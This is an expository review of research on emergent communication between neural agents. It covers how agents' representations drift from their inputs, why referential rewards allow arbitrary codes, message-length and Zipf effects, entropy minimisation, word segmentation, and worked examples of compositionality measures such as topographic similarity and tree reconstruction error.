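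The image-recognition network already placed photographs of similar things close together, and the researchers expected the agents to keep those similarities. Instead, the agents that learned to communicate drifted away from the input together. In the 96 of 100 runs where they learned, the sender's and receiver's similarities agreed with each other at 0.98, but each matched the input's at only 0.33. In the four failed runs, the agents agreed at 0.39 and stayed closer to the input, at 0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver.

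Photographs of the same concept became less alike in the agents' representations, with average similarity falling from 1.94 to 0.57 on a standardised scale. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 for the sender, while the similarity between photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. These results count against the harmless explanation that the agents had stopped distinguishing one dog from another because the game never required it. Photographs of the same concept would then have become more alike.

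In the version with different photographs, the result was similar but weaker. The agents scored 0.90 for agreement with each other and 0.40 and 0.37 for matching the input, and only 19 of 100 runs reached the researchers' threshold for success.

They then tested trained agents on vectors of random numbers, which contain no objects at all. The table gives the success rates, with chance at 50%:

| Trained on | Tested on the same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
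|---|---|---|---|
| The same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents trained on different photographs did better on noise images than on the game they had trained for. Their symbols therefore did not mean things like "dog" or "chair", since those meanings would not apply to noise.

These results would follow if the sender used one symbol when the target's vector had a larger value than the distractor's on some fixed combination of entries, and another symbol when it had a smaller value. This rule works as well for two lists of random numbers as for a dog and a chair, because any two lists almost always differ. It works less well when the agents see different photographs, because which value is larger may change from one photograph of a dog to another. The features are low-level in the sense that they do not correspond to objects, but they need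 not be pixel values, since the agents received vectors from near the top of the image-recognition network.

In a further test, Bouchacourt and Baroni showed the sender 1,000 pairs of noise vectors twice, switching which vector was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs, and they concluded that it was comparing the two inputs rather than describing either one by itself. With 100 symbols, this result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a sender that gave every vector a fixed name and used all the names equally often would also change its symbol 99% of the time. With two symbols, such a sender would change its symbol only half the time. The researchers report the same general patterns for vocabularies from 2 to 1,000 symbols. Together with the success rates above, this makes comparison the most likely explanation.

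### Why the reward permits arbitrary groupings

Most later games show the sender only the target, so it cannot compare the target with the other candidates. Each message must then stand for a fixed set of items, but the reward doesn't require those items to have anything in common. The theorem of Ben Zion and colleagues therefore guarantees semantic consistency for optimal reconstruction codes but not for optimal referential ones. With the sixteen coloured shapes, agents won the referential game as often with a code that had jumbled groups as with one that named colours, but the jumbled code was no help in rebuilding the item.

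In the referential game with one distractor and an ideal receiver, the best sender minimises Σ P(m)², where P(m) is the share of items that get message m. This sum is the chance that the target and distractor share a message. It depends only on how often each message occurs, so a sender could assign items to messages at random and still be optimal, as long as it used all messages equally often. In the reconstruction game, the ideal receiver outputs the average of the items that share the message, and the loss becomes Σ P(m) Var(X | m), where Var(X | m) is the average squared distance of those items from their mean. A code is consistent exactly when this sum is smaller than the variance of all the items together, so training pushes directly towards consistency.

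Ben Zion and colleagues found that trained referential codes were partly consistent, which the theorem does not rule out. They used images of single coloured shapes and of handwritten digits, with 40 distractors, and compared the variance within each message with that of a random code that used the messages equally often. On the shapes, the variance was about 48% lower than the random code's after training in the reconstruction game and about 18% lower after training in the referential game. On the digits, the reductions were about 64% and 31%. The referential reward did not require this consistency, which presumably arose because it is easier for networks to treat similar images similarly.

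On the shapes, too, consistency and success in the game did not go together. The agents trained on the referential game found the target among 41 candidates 62% of the time. Those trained on reconstruction found it only 32% of the time, although their messages grouped the images better. On the digits, the reconstruction agents did better on both measures.

The result has two limits that matter for photographs. It measures meaning by distance between inputs, and two pictures of the same dog can be far apart pixel by pixel. A consistent code may also be unreadable to outsiders. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a reconstruction score stays the same if the sender swaps the code's words consistently and the receiver undoes the swap, so no such score can show that a third party would understand the messages.

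### Showing the two agents different views

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, ran the referential game at a much larger scale. They used 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 categories and trained the agents' image networks from scratch, without human labels. The sender saw only the target and sent one of 2,048 symbols. The receiver had to find the target among 127 distractors, where random guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time.

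Agents could succeed in this game with an arbitrary code. If a sender spread the photographs evenly over the 2,048 symbols regardless of their content, an ideal receiver with access to the assignment would still succeed about 97% of the time.

To prevent this, the researchers randomly cropped, resized, recoloured and blurred each photograph, separately for the two agents. A symbol that depends on exact pixel values then fails, because the receiver sees different values. The changes mostly preserve the content, such as a bird on a branch. The different-photographs game of 2016 had a similar purpose, but unlike this method, it needed people to label the photographs first.

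| Training | New photographs, familiar categories | New categories | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical images, separate image networks | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Identical images, one shared image network | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered images, separate image networks | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered images, one shared image network | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

Agents trained on altered images scored about ten points lower on new photographs and exactly at chance on noise. Agents trained on identical images scored almost as well on 80 categories absent from training as on familiar ones. They could also communicate about noise, so their codes probably carried over to new categories because the codes depended little on what the photographs showed.

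Dessì and colleagues also compared the symbols with the photographs' category labels, because failing on noise does not prove that symbols have sensible meanings. They used normalised mutual information, which is 0 if a symbol gives no information about the category and 1 if each determines the other. Training on altered images with separate networks gave 0.58, close to the 0.59 they got by clustering the photographs with a standard method on features from SimCLR, a system designed to learn visual features without labels. Training on identical images gave 0.50 with separate networks and a score no better than chance with a shared network.

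The most common symbols covered groups such as birds on branches, dogs indoors and objects glowing in the dark. People can recognise these groups, although English has no single word for them. The sender's image network also learned useful features. A simple classifier built on it named the object correctly 59.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for SimCLR. After training on identical images, accuracy was below 5%.

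This is the strongest evidence that a referential game can produce symbols with stable, partly interpretable meanings, but each message had only one symbol, so it doesn't show whether symbols with such meanings would combine. For longer messages, *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents an algorithm that partly replaces inspection by eye. The algorithm groups messages by an attribute of the images, such as the shape shown, and looks for positions that hold the same symbol throughout a group. It then discards positions that never vary in any group. It can find only meanings that correspond to attributes the experimenter has listed.

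### Keeping the agents close to their input

Dessì and colleagues changed the images, whereas Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, tried to correct the drift directly. Their agents viewed everyday photographs through DINOv2, a more recent pretrained image network, and the receiver chose between two photographs of the same category. The agents' representations still converged on each other while moving away from the input, and the agents still communicated about noise at better than chance. The drift also appeared with different channel sizes and other image networks. Because the sender saw only the target, the agents' success on noise cannot come from the sender comparing the two images, so the sender must have been reporting some property of the target that noise also has.

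They also found that runs in which the agents agreed more closely had higher topographic similarity (r = 0.838). This score is the rank correlation between distances among items and distances among messages, and researchers commonly use it to measure compositionality. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that it may partly reflect how far the agents have aligned with each other, so a change in the score need not mean that the structure of the code has changed.

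Their remedy adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = (1 − A) + (1 − B) + (1 − C)

A is the alignment between sender and receiver, B between sender and input, and C between receiver and input. All three are needed because the agents can align perfectly with each other while both become less aligned with the photographs. The penalty stopped the drift and raised topographic similarity without reducing success in the game.

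The penalty did not make the codes more useful, though. The researchers tested the agents on Winoground, a set of image pairs whose captions use the same words in different arrangements, such as a tree smashed into a car and a car smashed into a tree. The agents did no better than those trained without the penalty, and they still did better than chance on noise. This is probably because the penalty controls how the agents represent images but not which properties they mention. The penalty also requires the agents to share internal information, so, like passing gradients through the channel, it is a poor model of how separate speakers learn.

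### Perception and code shape each other

The features a sender mentions depend on which ones its image network makes easy to see. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, using 64 objects that combined four colours, four sizes and four shapes. The sender and receiver saw the same object, possibly against different backgrounds, and the receiver chose among three candidates. Messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of four, which allowed 64 messages, exactly enough for each object to have its own.

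Before the game, the researchers trained the image networks to recognise the objects, and biased some of the networks towards particular attributes. For a colour bias, the training label for a tiny red cylinder assigned part of its weight to the other 15 red objects, which made the network represent red objects similarly. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about each attribute a message removed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.868 for attributes the agents were biased towards and 0.468 for the others. Networks without any deliberate bias were still biased towards colour, perhaps because images are encoded as separate red, green and blue values.

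All pairs of agents won between 91% and 97% of rounds on average. With only two distractors, agents could win about 95% of the time by describing colour and size but never shape, so a high success rate doesn't show that their code covers all three attributes. Agents whose networks had a bias towards all three attributes did best, at 96.8%, and described the attributes most evenly. The sender's bias influenced the code more than the receiver's did.

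Communication also influenced perception. When Ohmer and colleagues let the image networks keep learning during the game, an agent with the ordinary colour preference became better at representing shape if its partner's messages were mostly about shape. Playing the game also brought its internal similarities closer to the objects' real attributes. Bouchacourt and Baroni found the opposite drift, probably because the set-ups differed. In Ohmer and colleagues' game, the sender could not see the distractors, the backgrounds varied, and the agents kept practising object recognition as they played. Without that practice, playing the game did not improve their representations overall.

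Agents with different image networks have less in common for their symbols to refer to. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, studied this outside the referential game, with no reward for picking out a target. One agent proposes a message for an image, and the other accepts or rejects it based on how well the message fits its own view of the image. When the image networks were identical, an agent could use its partner's message to find the right image among ten candidates 75.5% of the time. This fell to 62.0% when one network was a smaller version of the other, and to 35.5% when the networks were trained with different methods.

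The smaller version led to 39% fewer shared messages, though each still covered a visually coherent set of images. The more different networks shared even fewer messages, which covered broader, more mixed sets. These figures come from three runs per pairing. The same paper describes a 2025 study by Mahaut and colleagues, in which communities of different pretrained image networks did play a referential game and learned a shared code for high-level features of the images. Agents that perceive images differently can therefore still develop a code about image content, but their differences limit how fine its distinctions can be.

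## Message length, frequency and synonyms

Human languages share statistical regularities that researchers can check without knowing what any word means. For example, common words tend to be short, and the order of letters indicates where words end. If an invented code lacks one of these regularities, its absence can help researchers identify which pressures on human speakers are missing from the game.

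### Frequent items get the longest messages

According to Zipf's law of abbreviation, the more often people use a word, the shorter it tends to be. English speakers, for example, use "the" far more often than "refrigerator". The linguist George Kingsley Zipf argued that speakers shorten the words they use most to save effort, as long as listeners can still tell words apart. Sceptics reply that typing at random, including on the space bar, also produces "words" that obey the law.

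Chaabouni and colleagues tested the law on neural agents in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*. In their reconstruction game, the sender saw one of 1,000 items and the receiver had to identify it from the sender's message. The items had no attributes, so each was like an abstract word that the sender had to give a form. The most frequent item came up 13% of the time, the second most frequent half as often, the third a third as often, and so on. In the setup closest to human alphabets, the vocabulary had 40 symbols, including the stop symbol, and messages could be up to 30 symbols long.

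The most efficient code would use the stop symbol alone for the most frequent item, one symbol plus the stop for the next 39, and two symbols plus the stop for the rest. Its messages would average 2.29 symbols, weighted by how often each item occurs. English words average 3.68 letters on the same measure and Arabic words 3.14. The trained agents' messages averaged 29.40, almost the maximum.

The most frequent items had the longest messages, the reverse of Zipf's law of abbreviation. The researchers shuffled the message lengths among the items 100,000 times, and the real code's average length, weighted by item frequency, was greater than that of almost every shuffled code. The same happened with vocabularies of 5 and 10 symbols. With 1,000 symbols, nearly all messages reached the maximum length, so length no longer depended on frequency. A large earlier survey of human and animal communication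 had found no system that was significantly inefficient in this way.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced the pattern to the receiver. Untrained senders choose symbols at random, much like the monkey, and their messages follow Zipf's law if the vocabulary is small and every item must have its own message. Untrained receivers, however, already distinguish the long messages of trained senders better than short codes or human words. The receiver therefore gains from long messages, and sending them takes no more effort. The researchers cite an experiment in which people also preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort.

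Adding a cost of 0.5 per symbol to the loss reduced the average message length to 7.22, and the code then obeyed the law. But fewer runs succeeded, and if the cost was too high the agents could not learn to communicate.

### Lazy senders and impatient receivers

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, tested which symbols in the long messages mattered by replacing one at a time with a random symbol and checking whether the receiver's answer changed. Only 11% of symbols made a difference, about three per message, and these were at the very end. With the other symbols removed, the messages obeyed Zipf's law.

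They then changed both agents. The "lazy" sender pays a cost per symbol that depends on the pair's accuracy:

cost per symbol = accuracy⁴⁵ / 10

The length penalty is about 0.0009 at 90% accuracy and about 0.064 at 99%. The agents can therefore try out long messages and develop a working code before the penalty pushes them to shorten it. The impatient receiver guesses after every symbol, and the loss averages over all its guesses, which rewards messages that identify the item early.

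| Code | Mean length, all items equal | Mean length, weighted by frequency | Symbols that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 29.6 | 29.91 | 11% |
| Lazy sender, impatient receiver | 5.49 | 3.78 | 60% |
| Four human languages | 5.46 | 3.55 | not measured |
| Most efficient code | 2.96 | 2.29 | 100% |

Making only the receiver impatient was enough to produce Zipf's law, but the messages stayed around 20 symbols long. Making only the sender lazy had almost no effect. With an ordinary receiver, the information comes at the end of the message, so shortening the message reduced accuracy, which in turn removed the length cost. The sender probably failed to shorten its messages because the cost was applied gradually, since the constant cost in the 2019 experiment did shorten messages for an ordinary receiver.

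Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, offer another explanation for the long messages. They prove that training for success alone is equivalent to training with a built-in assumption that all possible messages are equally likely. With 39 symbols besides the stop, each extra position multiplies the number of messages by 39, so about 97% of possible messages have the maximum length. A penalty per symbol counteracts this, but by their formula it favours short messages only if it exceeds the natural logarithm of 39, about 3.7. The 2019 code obeyed Zipf's law at a penalty of 0.5, so the assumption cannot fully explain the long messages. Ueda and Taniguchi present it as adding to explanations based on the agents' biases.

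### No more information than the task needs

A long message does not necessarily carry much information. If each of 1,000 items has its own message, the code distinguishes the same 1,000 items whether the messages have three symbols or thirty. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* measures information by the entropy of the messages, in bits, instead of by their length.

In one of its games, the sender sees a number from 0 to 255 as eight binary digits and sends one of 1,024 symbols. The receiver already knows some of the digits and must give the whole number. If the receiver lacks three digits, the sender needs only eight different symbols, or 3 bits, although it could send the full number, which takes 8 bits. Pairs that learned the game sent close to the minimum number of bits under all three training methods tested. The same was true when the sender saw images of two handwritten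 digits and the receiver had to sort them into between 2 and 100 classes.

Message entropy fell during training when it started above the minimum the task required and rose when it started below it, so the agents were not simply stopping at the first code that worked. Pairs of agents also came closer to that minimum when a lower Gumbel-softmax temperature made the training messages more nearly discrete.

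In the one exception, the receiver already knew all eight digits. The sender's messages still carried information, but shuffling them barely changed the receiver's answers. The pressure towards simplicity seems to act only when the receiver uses the messages.

Human languages also tend to leave out words that would rarely help. Most distinguish grandmothers from grandfathers, but few have separate words for a mother's mother and a father's mother. The result also helps explain why the agents in the two-photograph game compared low-level properties instead of naming what they saw. Naming one of about 500 categories takes about 9 bits, while a comparison takes only a few. Agents therefore have little reason to develop a rich code unless the task requires one.

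More recent evidence is weaker, and the question remains open. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* generated a wide variety of codes by automatically varying the training settings. Success and entropy were correlated (r = 0.57), but the codes did not strictly minimise entropy. Unlike human languages, which have a long tail of rare words, these codes used their common symbols about equally often and the others almost never.

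### Frequent items and irregular verbs

Frequency may also affect how regular a message is. The most common English verbs, such as "be", "go" and "say", are irregular, while rare verbs usually take "-ed". One explanation is that learners hear the common forms often enough to memorise them but have to build the rare ones by rule. In 2001, the linguist Simon Kirby found this pattern in a 25-item simulation of successive learners.

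Sevestre and Dupoux (2025), in *Frequency & Compositionality in Emergent Communication*, tested neural agents in a reconstruction game with about a million items. In the main set-up, each item had six attributes with ten possible values each, and some values were much more common than others. The researchers compared items made up only of the five most common values of each attribute with items made up only of the five rarest, measuring structure by topographic similarity, which is high when similar items get similar messages.

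The median score was about 0.28 for frequent items and 0.38 for rare ones. In the control runs, where all values were equally common, both groups scored 0.28 to 0.29. The gap therefore arose because the rare items became more regular, while the frequent items stayed about the same. With a stronger skew in frequency, the rare items reached about 0.45 and the frequent ones 0.32. The comparison with irregular verbs is looser than it seems.

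A second set-up used three attributes of 100 values each and divided items into ten groups by frequency. The most frequent group scored about 0.35, while the other nine scored between 0.39 and 0.42 with no trend among them. This roughly resembles English verbs, which are mostly regular with a small irregular group, although all ten groups scored higher than the control runs.

The gap between groups depended on how long the agents trained. After 250 rounds, scores were between 0.35 and 0.45, but after 1,200 they had fallen to between 0.30 and 0.40 and the gap had mostly disappeared. Sevestre and Dupoux conclude that structure comes from limited exposure. Agents that have seldom seen an item need a regular code to describe it, but with enough practice they can learn special forms even for fairly rare items.

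Shorter messages do not explain the gap in structure between frequent and rare items. Adding a lazy sender and an impatient receiver cut messages from about 30 symbols to 14 for frequent items and 21 for rare ones, but the gap stayed the same. The researchers did not examine the messages themselves, so it is unclear whether frequent items have irregular forms like "went".

### Looking for words

In human languages, the units that carry meaning usually consist of several sounds or letters that mean nothing alone. The linguist Zellig Harris noticed in 1955 that word boundaries affect how predictable the next letter is. Very few letters can follow "refrigerat", but the word after "refrigerator" could begin with almost any letter. Uncertainty about the next letter therefore tends to decrease through a word and increase at its end, so an algorithm can split text into words by cutting wherever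 the uncertainty increases.

Ueda, Ishii and Miyao applied this method to codes from a reconstruction game in *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages Based on Harris's Articulation Scheme* (2023). An algorithm will always find places to cut, so they needed to check whether the pieces meant anything. They expected real words to pass three tests:

1. Items with more attributes should need messages with more pieces.
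2. Attributes with more values should lead to a larger stock of different pieces.
3. Topographic similarity should be higher when calculated on pieces than on single symbols, since "apple" has a meaning and "p" does not.

The codes met some of the method's preconditions but failed all three tests.

Ueda and Taniguchi got further by changing the training objective. Their receiver also learned to predict the sender's next symbol, and the objective penalised messages that were hard to predict. Most symbols therefore had to be predictable, and the exceptions came mainly where new information arrived. Every design had 4,096 items, ranging from two attributes with 64 values each to twelve with 2 each. The codes passed the first two tests but failed the third because the score for single symbols rose even more than the score for pieces, perhaps because the same piece had several spellings.

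These methods use only the symbols, but *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) also uses the meanings. Its algorithm finds the string of symbols and the meaning that best predict each other across all messages, records them as a unit, deletes them from the messages and repeats. On English words, it recovered units such as "-ed" for the past tense. In one invented code, 7 7 meant "not blue" and 3 12 3 meant "blue or yellow". Across five codes, the average unit had between 1.5 and 3.1 symbols, so treating each symbol as a word can miss much of a code's structure.

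Agents with a small vocabulary must combine symbols to express a single meaning. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2026) gave agents items modelled on verbs, with 42 "roots" and a few attributes with fewer values, such as tense and person. The agents had only eight symbols, too few to give each root its own. To see whether the agents merged attributes, as the Spanish ending "-amos" merges person, number and tense, the researchers treated two attributes as one and checked whether topographic similarity rose. The codes mostly merged grammatical attributes with one another and left the roots separate, as human languages do.

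### Several forms for one meaning

Boldt and Mortensen also measured how many forms each meaning had and how many meanings each form had. All five codes had more synonyms than ambiguous forms, probably because ambiguity causes the receiver to make mistakes, while spare synonyms do no harm. In the simplest code, the entropy of the forms for a given meaning was 1.52 bits, equivalent to about three equally common synonyms, while the entropy of the meanings for a given form was 0.58 bits. The exact figures are uncertain because nobody knows the true units of an invented code. The algorithm's mistakes usually add or drop a symbol, which could make one form look like two.

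Human languages tend to avoid exact synonyms, a tendency linguists call the principle of contrast. *Optimization models of natural communication* (2014) derives a version of this principle from the pressure to keep the entropy of word use low, because a second word for the same meaning adds entropy without adding information.

Neural codes can have low entropy and still contain synonyms, because the experiments measured entropy over whole messages. A sender could use one symbol for "red" when describing circles and another when describing squares, and the entropy would not change as long as each item kept a single message. The receiver would have to learn both symbols, but the reward does not penalise that. Bailey and colleagues want measures of compositionality that can recognise structure in such codes.

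## How compositionality is measured

Training a pair of agents produces a list of items and the message for each one. A researcher can look for patterns in sixteen items by eye, but a million items require a numerical measure. Different measures assume different things about what a compositional code looks like, so the same code can get the maximum score on one and zero on another. They also differ in what the researcher must know in advance.

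Four items are few enough to score by hand:

| | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code A** | aa | ab | ba | bb |
| **Code B** | aa | bb | ba | ab |

In Code A, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In Code B, the second symbol still gives the shape, but the first is "a" for red squares and blue circles and "b" for blue squares and red circles. The first symbol by itself therefore carries no information about colour or shape. Both codes give every item its own message, so agents using either one could win every round.

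### Comparing distances

Topographic similarity comes from research on language evolution, and Lazaridou and colleagues were among the first to apply it to neural agents. The idea is that if messages consist of reusable parts, items that share attributes should get messages that share symbols. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each pair of items, count the attributes on which they differ.
2. For each pair of messages, find the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one message into the other.
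3. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation, ρ, between the two lists.

topographic similarity = ρ(item distances, message distances)

The four items form six pairs:

| Pair | Items | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
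| Blue square, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Code A's distances match the item distances exactly, so it scores 1. For Code B, each list has four 1s, which share the rank 2.5, and two 2s, which share the rank 5.5. The mean rank is 3.5, so the ranks deviate from it by −1 or +2. The products of the paired deviations add up to −6, and the squared deviations in each list add up to 12, so the correlation is −6/12 = −0.5. The correlation is negative, so Code B tends to give similar items dissimilar messages.

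A low positive score is hard to interpret. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained agents on attribute vectors for everyday concepts, the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.26. Untrained agents also gave similar objects somewhat similar messages, because neural networks tend to produce similar outputs for similar inputs. In one of the study's games with images, the agents used five messages that sorted the objects perfectly by colour, but the score was only 0.06 because the messages ignored shape and position, which also counted towards the distances between scenes.

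### Positions and counts

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, proposed two stricter measures. Both use the mutual information between a symbol s and an attribute a, I(s; a) = H(s) − H(s | a), which is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about s.

Positional disentanglement measures how far each position in a message depends on a single attribute:

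positional score = (1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

L is the length of the message and sⱼ is the symbol in position j. For each position, a₁ is the attribute that has the highest mutual information with sⱼ, and a₂ is the attribute that has the second highest. In Code A, the first symbol has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the colour removes all of this entropy and knowing the shape removes none, so the position scores (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The second position also scores 1, so the code's average is 1. In Code B, the second position scores 1, but the first scores 0 because knowing only the colour, or only the shape, still leaves an even chance of guessing the symbol wrong. The code's average is therefore 0.5.

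Bag-of-symbols disentanglement ignores order. It replaces the symbol in position j with nⱼ, the number of times symbol j occurs in the message, and averages over the V symbols in the vocabulary:

bag-of-symbols score = (1/V) Σⱼ [I(nⱼ; a₁) − I(nⱼ; a₂)] / H(nⱼ)

In Code A, the messages for the four items contain two, one, one and zero copies of "a", so the count has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Knowing either the colour or the shape reduces this by 0.5 bits, to 1 bit. The difference between the two reductions is 0, and the same is true of "b", so the code scores 0.

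Code A fails because it uses the same two symbols for colours and shapes, so their meaning depends on position. The messages for red circle (ab) and blue square (ba) contain the same symbols. English can do this too. Bailey and colleagues give the example of "orange orange", where word order shows which is the colour and which is the fruit. Code B scores higher on this measure, at 0.33, because two identical symbols always mean red and two different ones always mean blue. A third code, Code C, uses "a" and "b" for colours and "c" and "d" for shapes. Its messages are ac, ad, bc and bd, and it scores 1 on all three measures.

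Chaabouni and colleagues built miniature languages to show how the measures differ. In one, two symbols together gave the first attribute and a third symbol gave the second. It scored 1 on the positional measure but 0.82 on topographic similarity, a penalty they consider arguably unrelated to compositionality. In another, each symbol had a fixed meaning but could appear in different places. It scored 1 on the bag-of-symbols measure and 0.43 on the positional measure.

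The measures also agreed poorly on codes that agents invented. Topographic similarity correlated at 0.08 with the positional score and 0.38 with the bag-of-symbols score, and those two newer measures correlated at 0.31 with each other. Topographic similarity and the bag-of-symbols score fell as the number of possible messages grew, so scores from experiments with different vocabularies or message lengths are not directly comparable.

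### Matching symbols to concepts

Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, used a different test for a task in which one agent tells another which objects to collect. Their measure, context independence, is highest when each concept has one symbol and each symbol has one concept:

context independence = (1/|C|) Σ_c p(v_c | c) × p(c | v_c)

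C is the set of concepts, such as red or square, and v_c is the symbol that best predicts concept c. A statistical method from machine translation estimates the probabilities by aligning symbols with concepts, regardless of order. If the alignment is correct, Code C scores 1 and Code A scores 0.5. In Code A, red always produces an "a", but an "a" stands for red only half the time and for square the other half.

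One code in Bogin and colleagues' paper covers five colours and three object counts, and scores 0.74. Most messages combine a colour symbol with a number symbol, such as 7 6 for one yellow object. Symbol 8 always means blue, but the sender uses 9 for three blue objects. The score also depends on the size of the vocabulary and the number of concepts, so Bogin and colleagues consider it fair to compare only set-ups with the same values for both.

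### Rebuilding the messages from parts

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, starts from the formal definition of compositionality, that the message for a whole must follow from the messages for its parts. Tree reconstruction error measures how closely a code fits that definition:

1. The researcher describes how each item is built from its parts, for example ⟨red, square⟩. For more complex items, the description includes the order in which the parts combine.
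2. The researcher chooses a rule, *, for combining two parts and a distance, δ, for comparing messages.
3. An algorithm searches for the vector for each part that makes the combined vectors as close as possible to the real messages.
4. The average distance that remains is the error.

f̂(red square) = v_red * v_square

tree reconstruction error = (1/n) Σ δ(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the real message for item x, f̂(x) is the rebuilt message, and n is the number of items. An error of 0 means the code is exactly compositional under the chosen rule.

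To score the two codes, we write each message as four numbers, with one slot for "a" and one for "b" in each position, so that aa is (1, 0, 1, 0). The rule is addition, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. In Code A, red is (1, 0, 0, 0) and square is (0, 0, 1, 0), which add up to aa. The other three messages also equal the sums of their parts, so the error is 0.

In Code B, the second position works the same way, but the first doesn't. The first position's "a" slot should be 1 for the red square and the blue circle and 0 for the other two items. When the vectors are added, the red square and blue circle must have the same total as the red circle and blue square, because each pair contains red, blue, square and circle once. The totals should be 2 and 0, so even the best vectors leave an error of 2. The "b" slot adds another 2, so the average error over the four messages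 is 1. One wrong symbol would count as an error of 2 on this scale.

The error depends on the composition rule. Andreas proves that with no restriction on the rule, any code for distinct items can reach an error of 0, because the rule could be a lookup table containing every message. A useless code can also have a low error. If the sender gives every item the same message, addition reproduces that message perfectly. In Andreas's experiments with a reference game, many of the codes with low errors came from trivial strategies like this one, so the error means little without the success rate.

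Andreas also tested the measure on English noun pairs that people had rated for how far their meaning follows from the two words. Pairs with lower error had higher ratings, though the correlation was modest (ρ = −0.34). "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "nest egg" and "lip service" some of the highest.

The measures require different information and make different assumptions:

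| Measure | What the researcher must know or choose | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | A distance between items and a distance between messages | Similar items get similar messages |
| Positional disentanglement | The attributes of every item | Each position depends on one attribute |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | The attributes of every item | Each symbol depends on one attribute, in any position |
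| Context independence | The concepts in every item | One symbol per concept and one concept per symbol |
| Tree reconstruction error | The attributes of every item, how they combine, a rule and a distance | The chosen rule can build the messages from parts |

### Compositional codes with low scores

Human languages are compositional, but they also have synonyms, flexible word order, words with several meanings, and negation, all of which can lower a code's score. For example, Code D is Code C with two words for red, "a" for red squares and "e" for red circles. Code E is Code C with the shape before the colour for blue circles only.

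| Code | Messages, in the same order | Topographic similarity | Positional | Bag-of-symbols | Tree reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same symbols in both positions | aa, ab, ba, bb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: jumbled first symbol | aa, bb, ba, ab | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| C: separate symbols | ac, ad, bc, bd | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D: a synonym for red | ac, ed, bc, bd | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
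| E: one reversed message | ac, ad, bc, db | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Anyone who knew the five words of Code D could understand every message, but the code does not get a perfect score on any of the four measures. Its word for red depends on shape, so red square and red circle differ by two symbols instead of one, which lowers topographic similarity. The first position also depends partly on shape, which lowers the positional score. Context independence falls only to 0.875, because the synonym affects one concept out of four.

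The reversed message in Code E affects every measure except the bag-of-symbols score. Tree reconstruction error rises to 1, the same as for the jumbled Code B, because addition cannot move the colour symbol to the second position for blue circles alone. If the researcher instead described each message by its symbol counts, the error would be 0, but that description would not suit Code A, because its messages for red circle and blue square would become identical.

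Code B may be an example of context-dependent meaning. Suppose its first symbol gives the colour, but "a" means red for squares and blue for circles. The English word "good" shifts in a similar way, since a good cook and a good climber are good at different things. With four items, this rule is no shorter than the list of messages, so a low positional score seems fair. With a hundred colours and a shift that followed a pattern, the rule would be shorter than the list, but the positional score would still be low.

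Negation has a similar effect. Suppose a code has "x" for square, no word for circle, and "!" for "not", so that a red circle is "a!x". Topographic similarity is still 1 in the four-item world, because adding "!" is a single edit. But context independence falls to 0.75, even with a correct alignment, because "x" now appears in every message and the meaning of circle is divided between two symbols. In larger worlds, topographic similarity can fall too. Bailey and colleagues point out that negating an English sentence can change its meaning greatly while leaving nearly all of its words in place.

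*Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022) calls topographic similarity too rigid because it ignores context, word forms and the roles that words play in a sentence. One response is to measure each kind of variation separately. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) describes measures for synonymy, homonymy (one symbol with several meanings), freedom of word order, and entanglement (several attributes sharing the same positions), and argues that a code can vary a lot in these ways and still be compositional. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) reports three of these measures alongside topographic similarity. The measures help explain a low topographic similarity score, but they don't show whether a code is compositional. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* applied all four to its codes and found no clear trend across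 two datasets.

### Testing the measures on constructed codes

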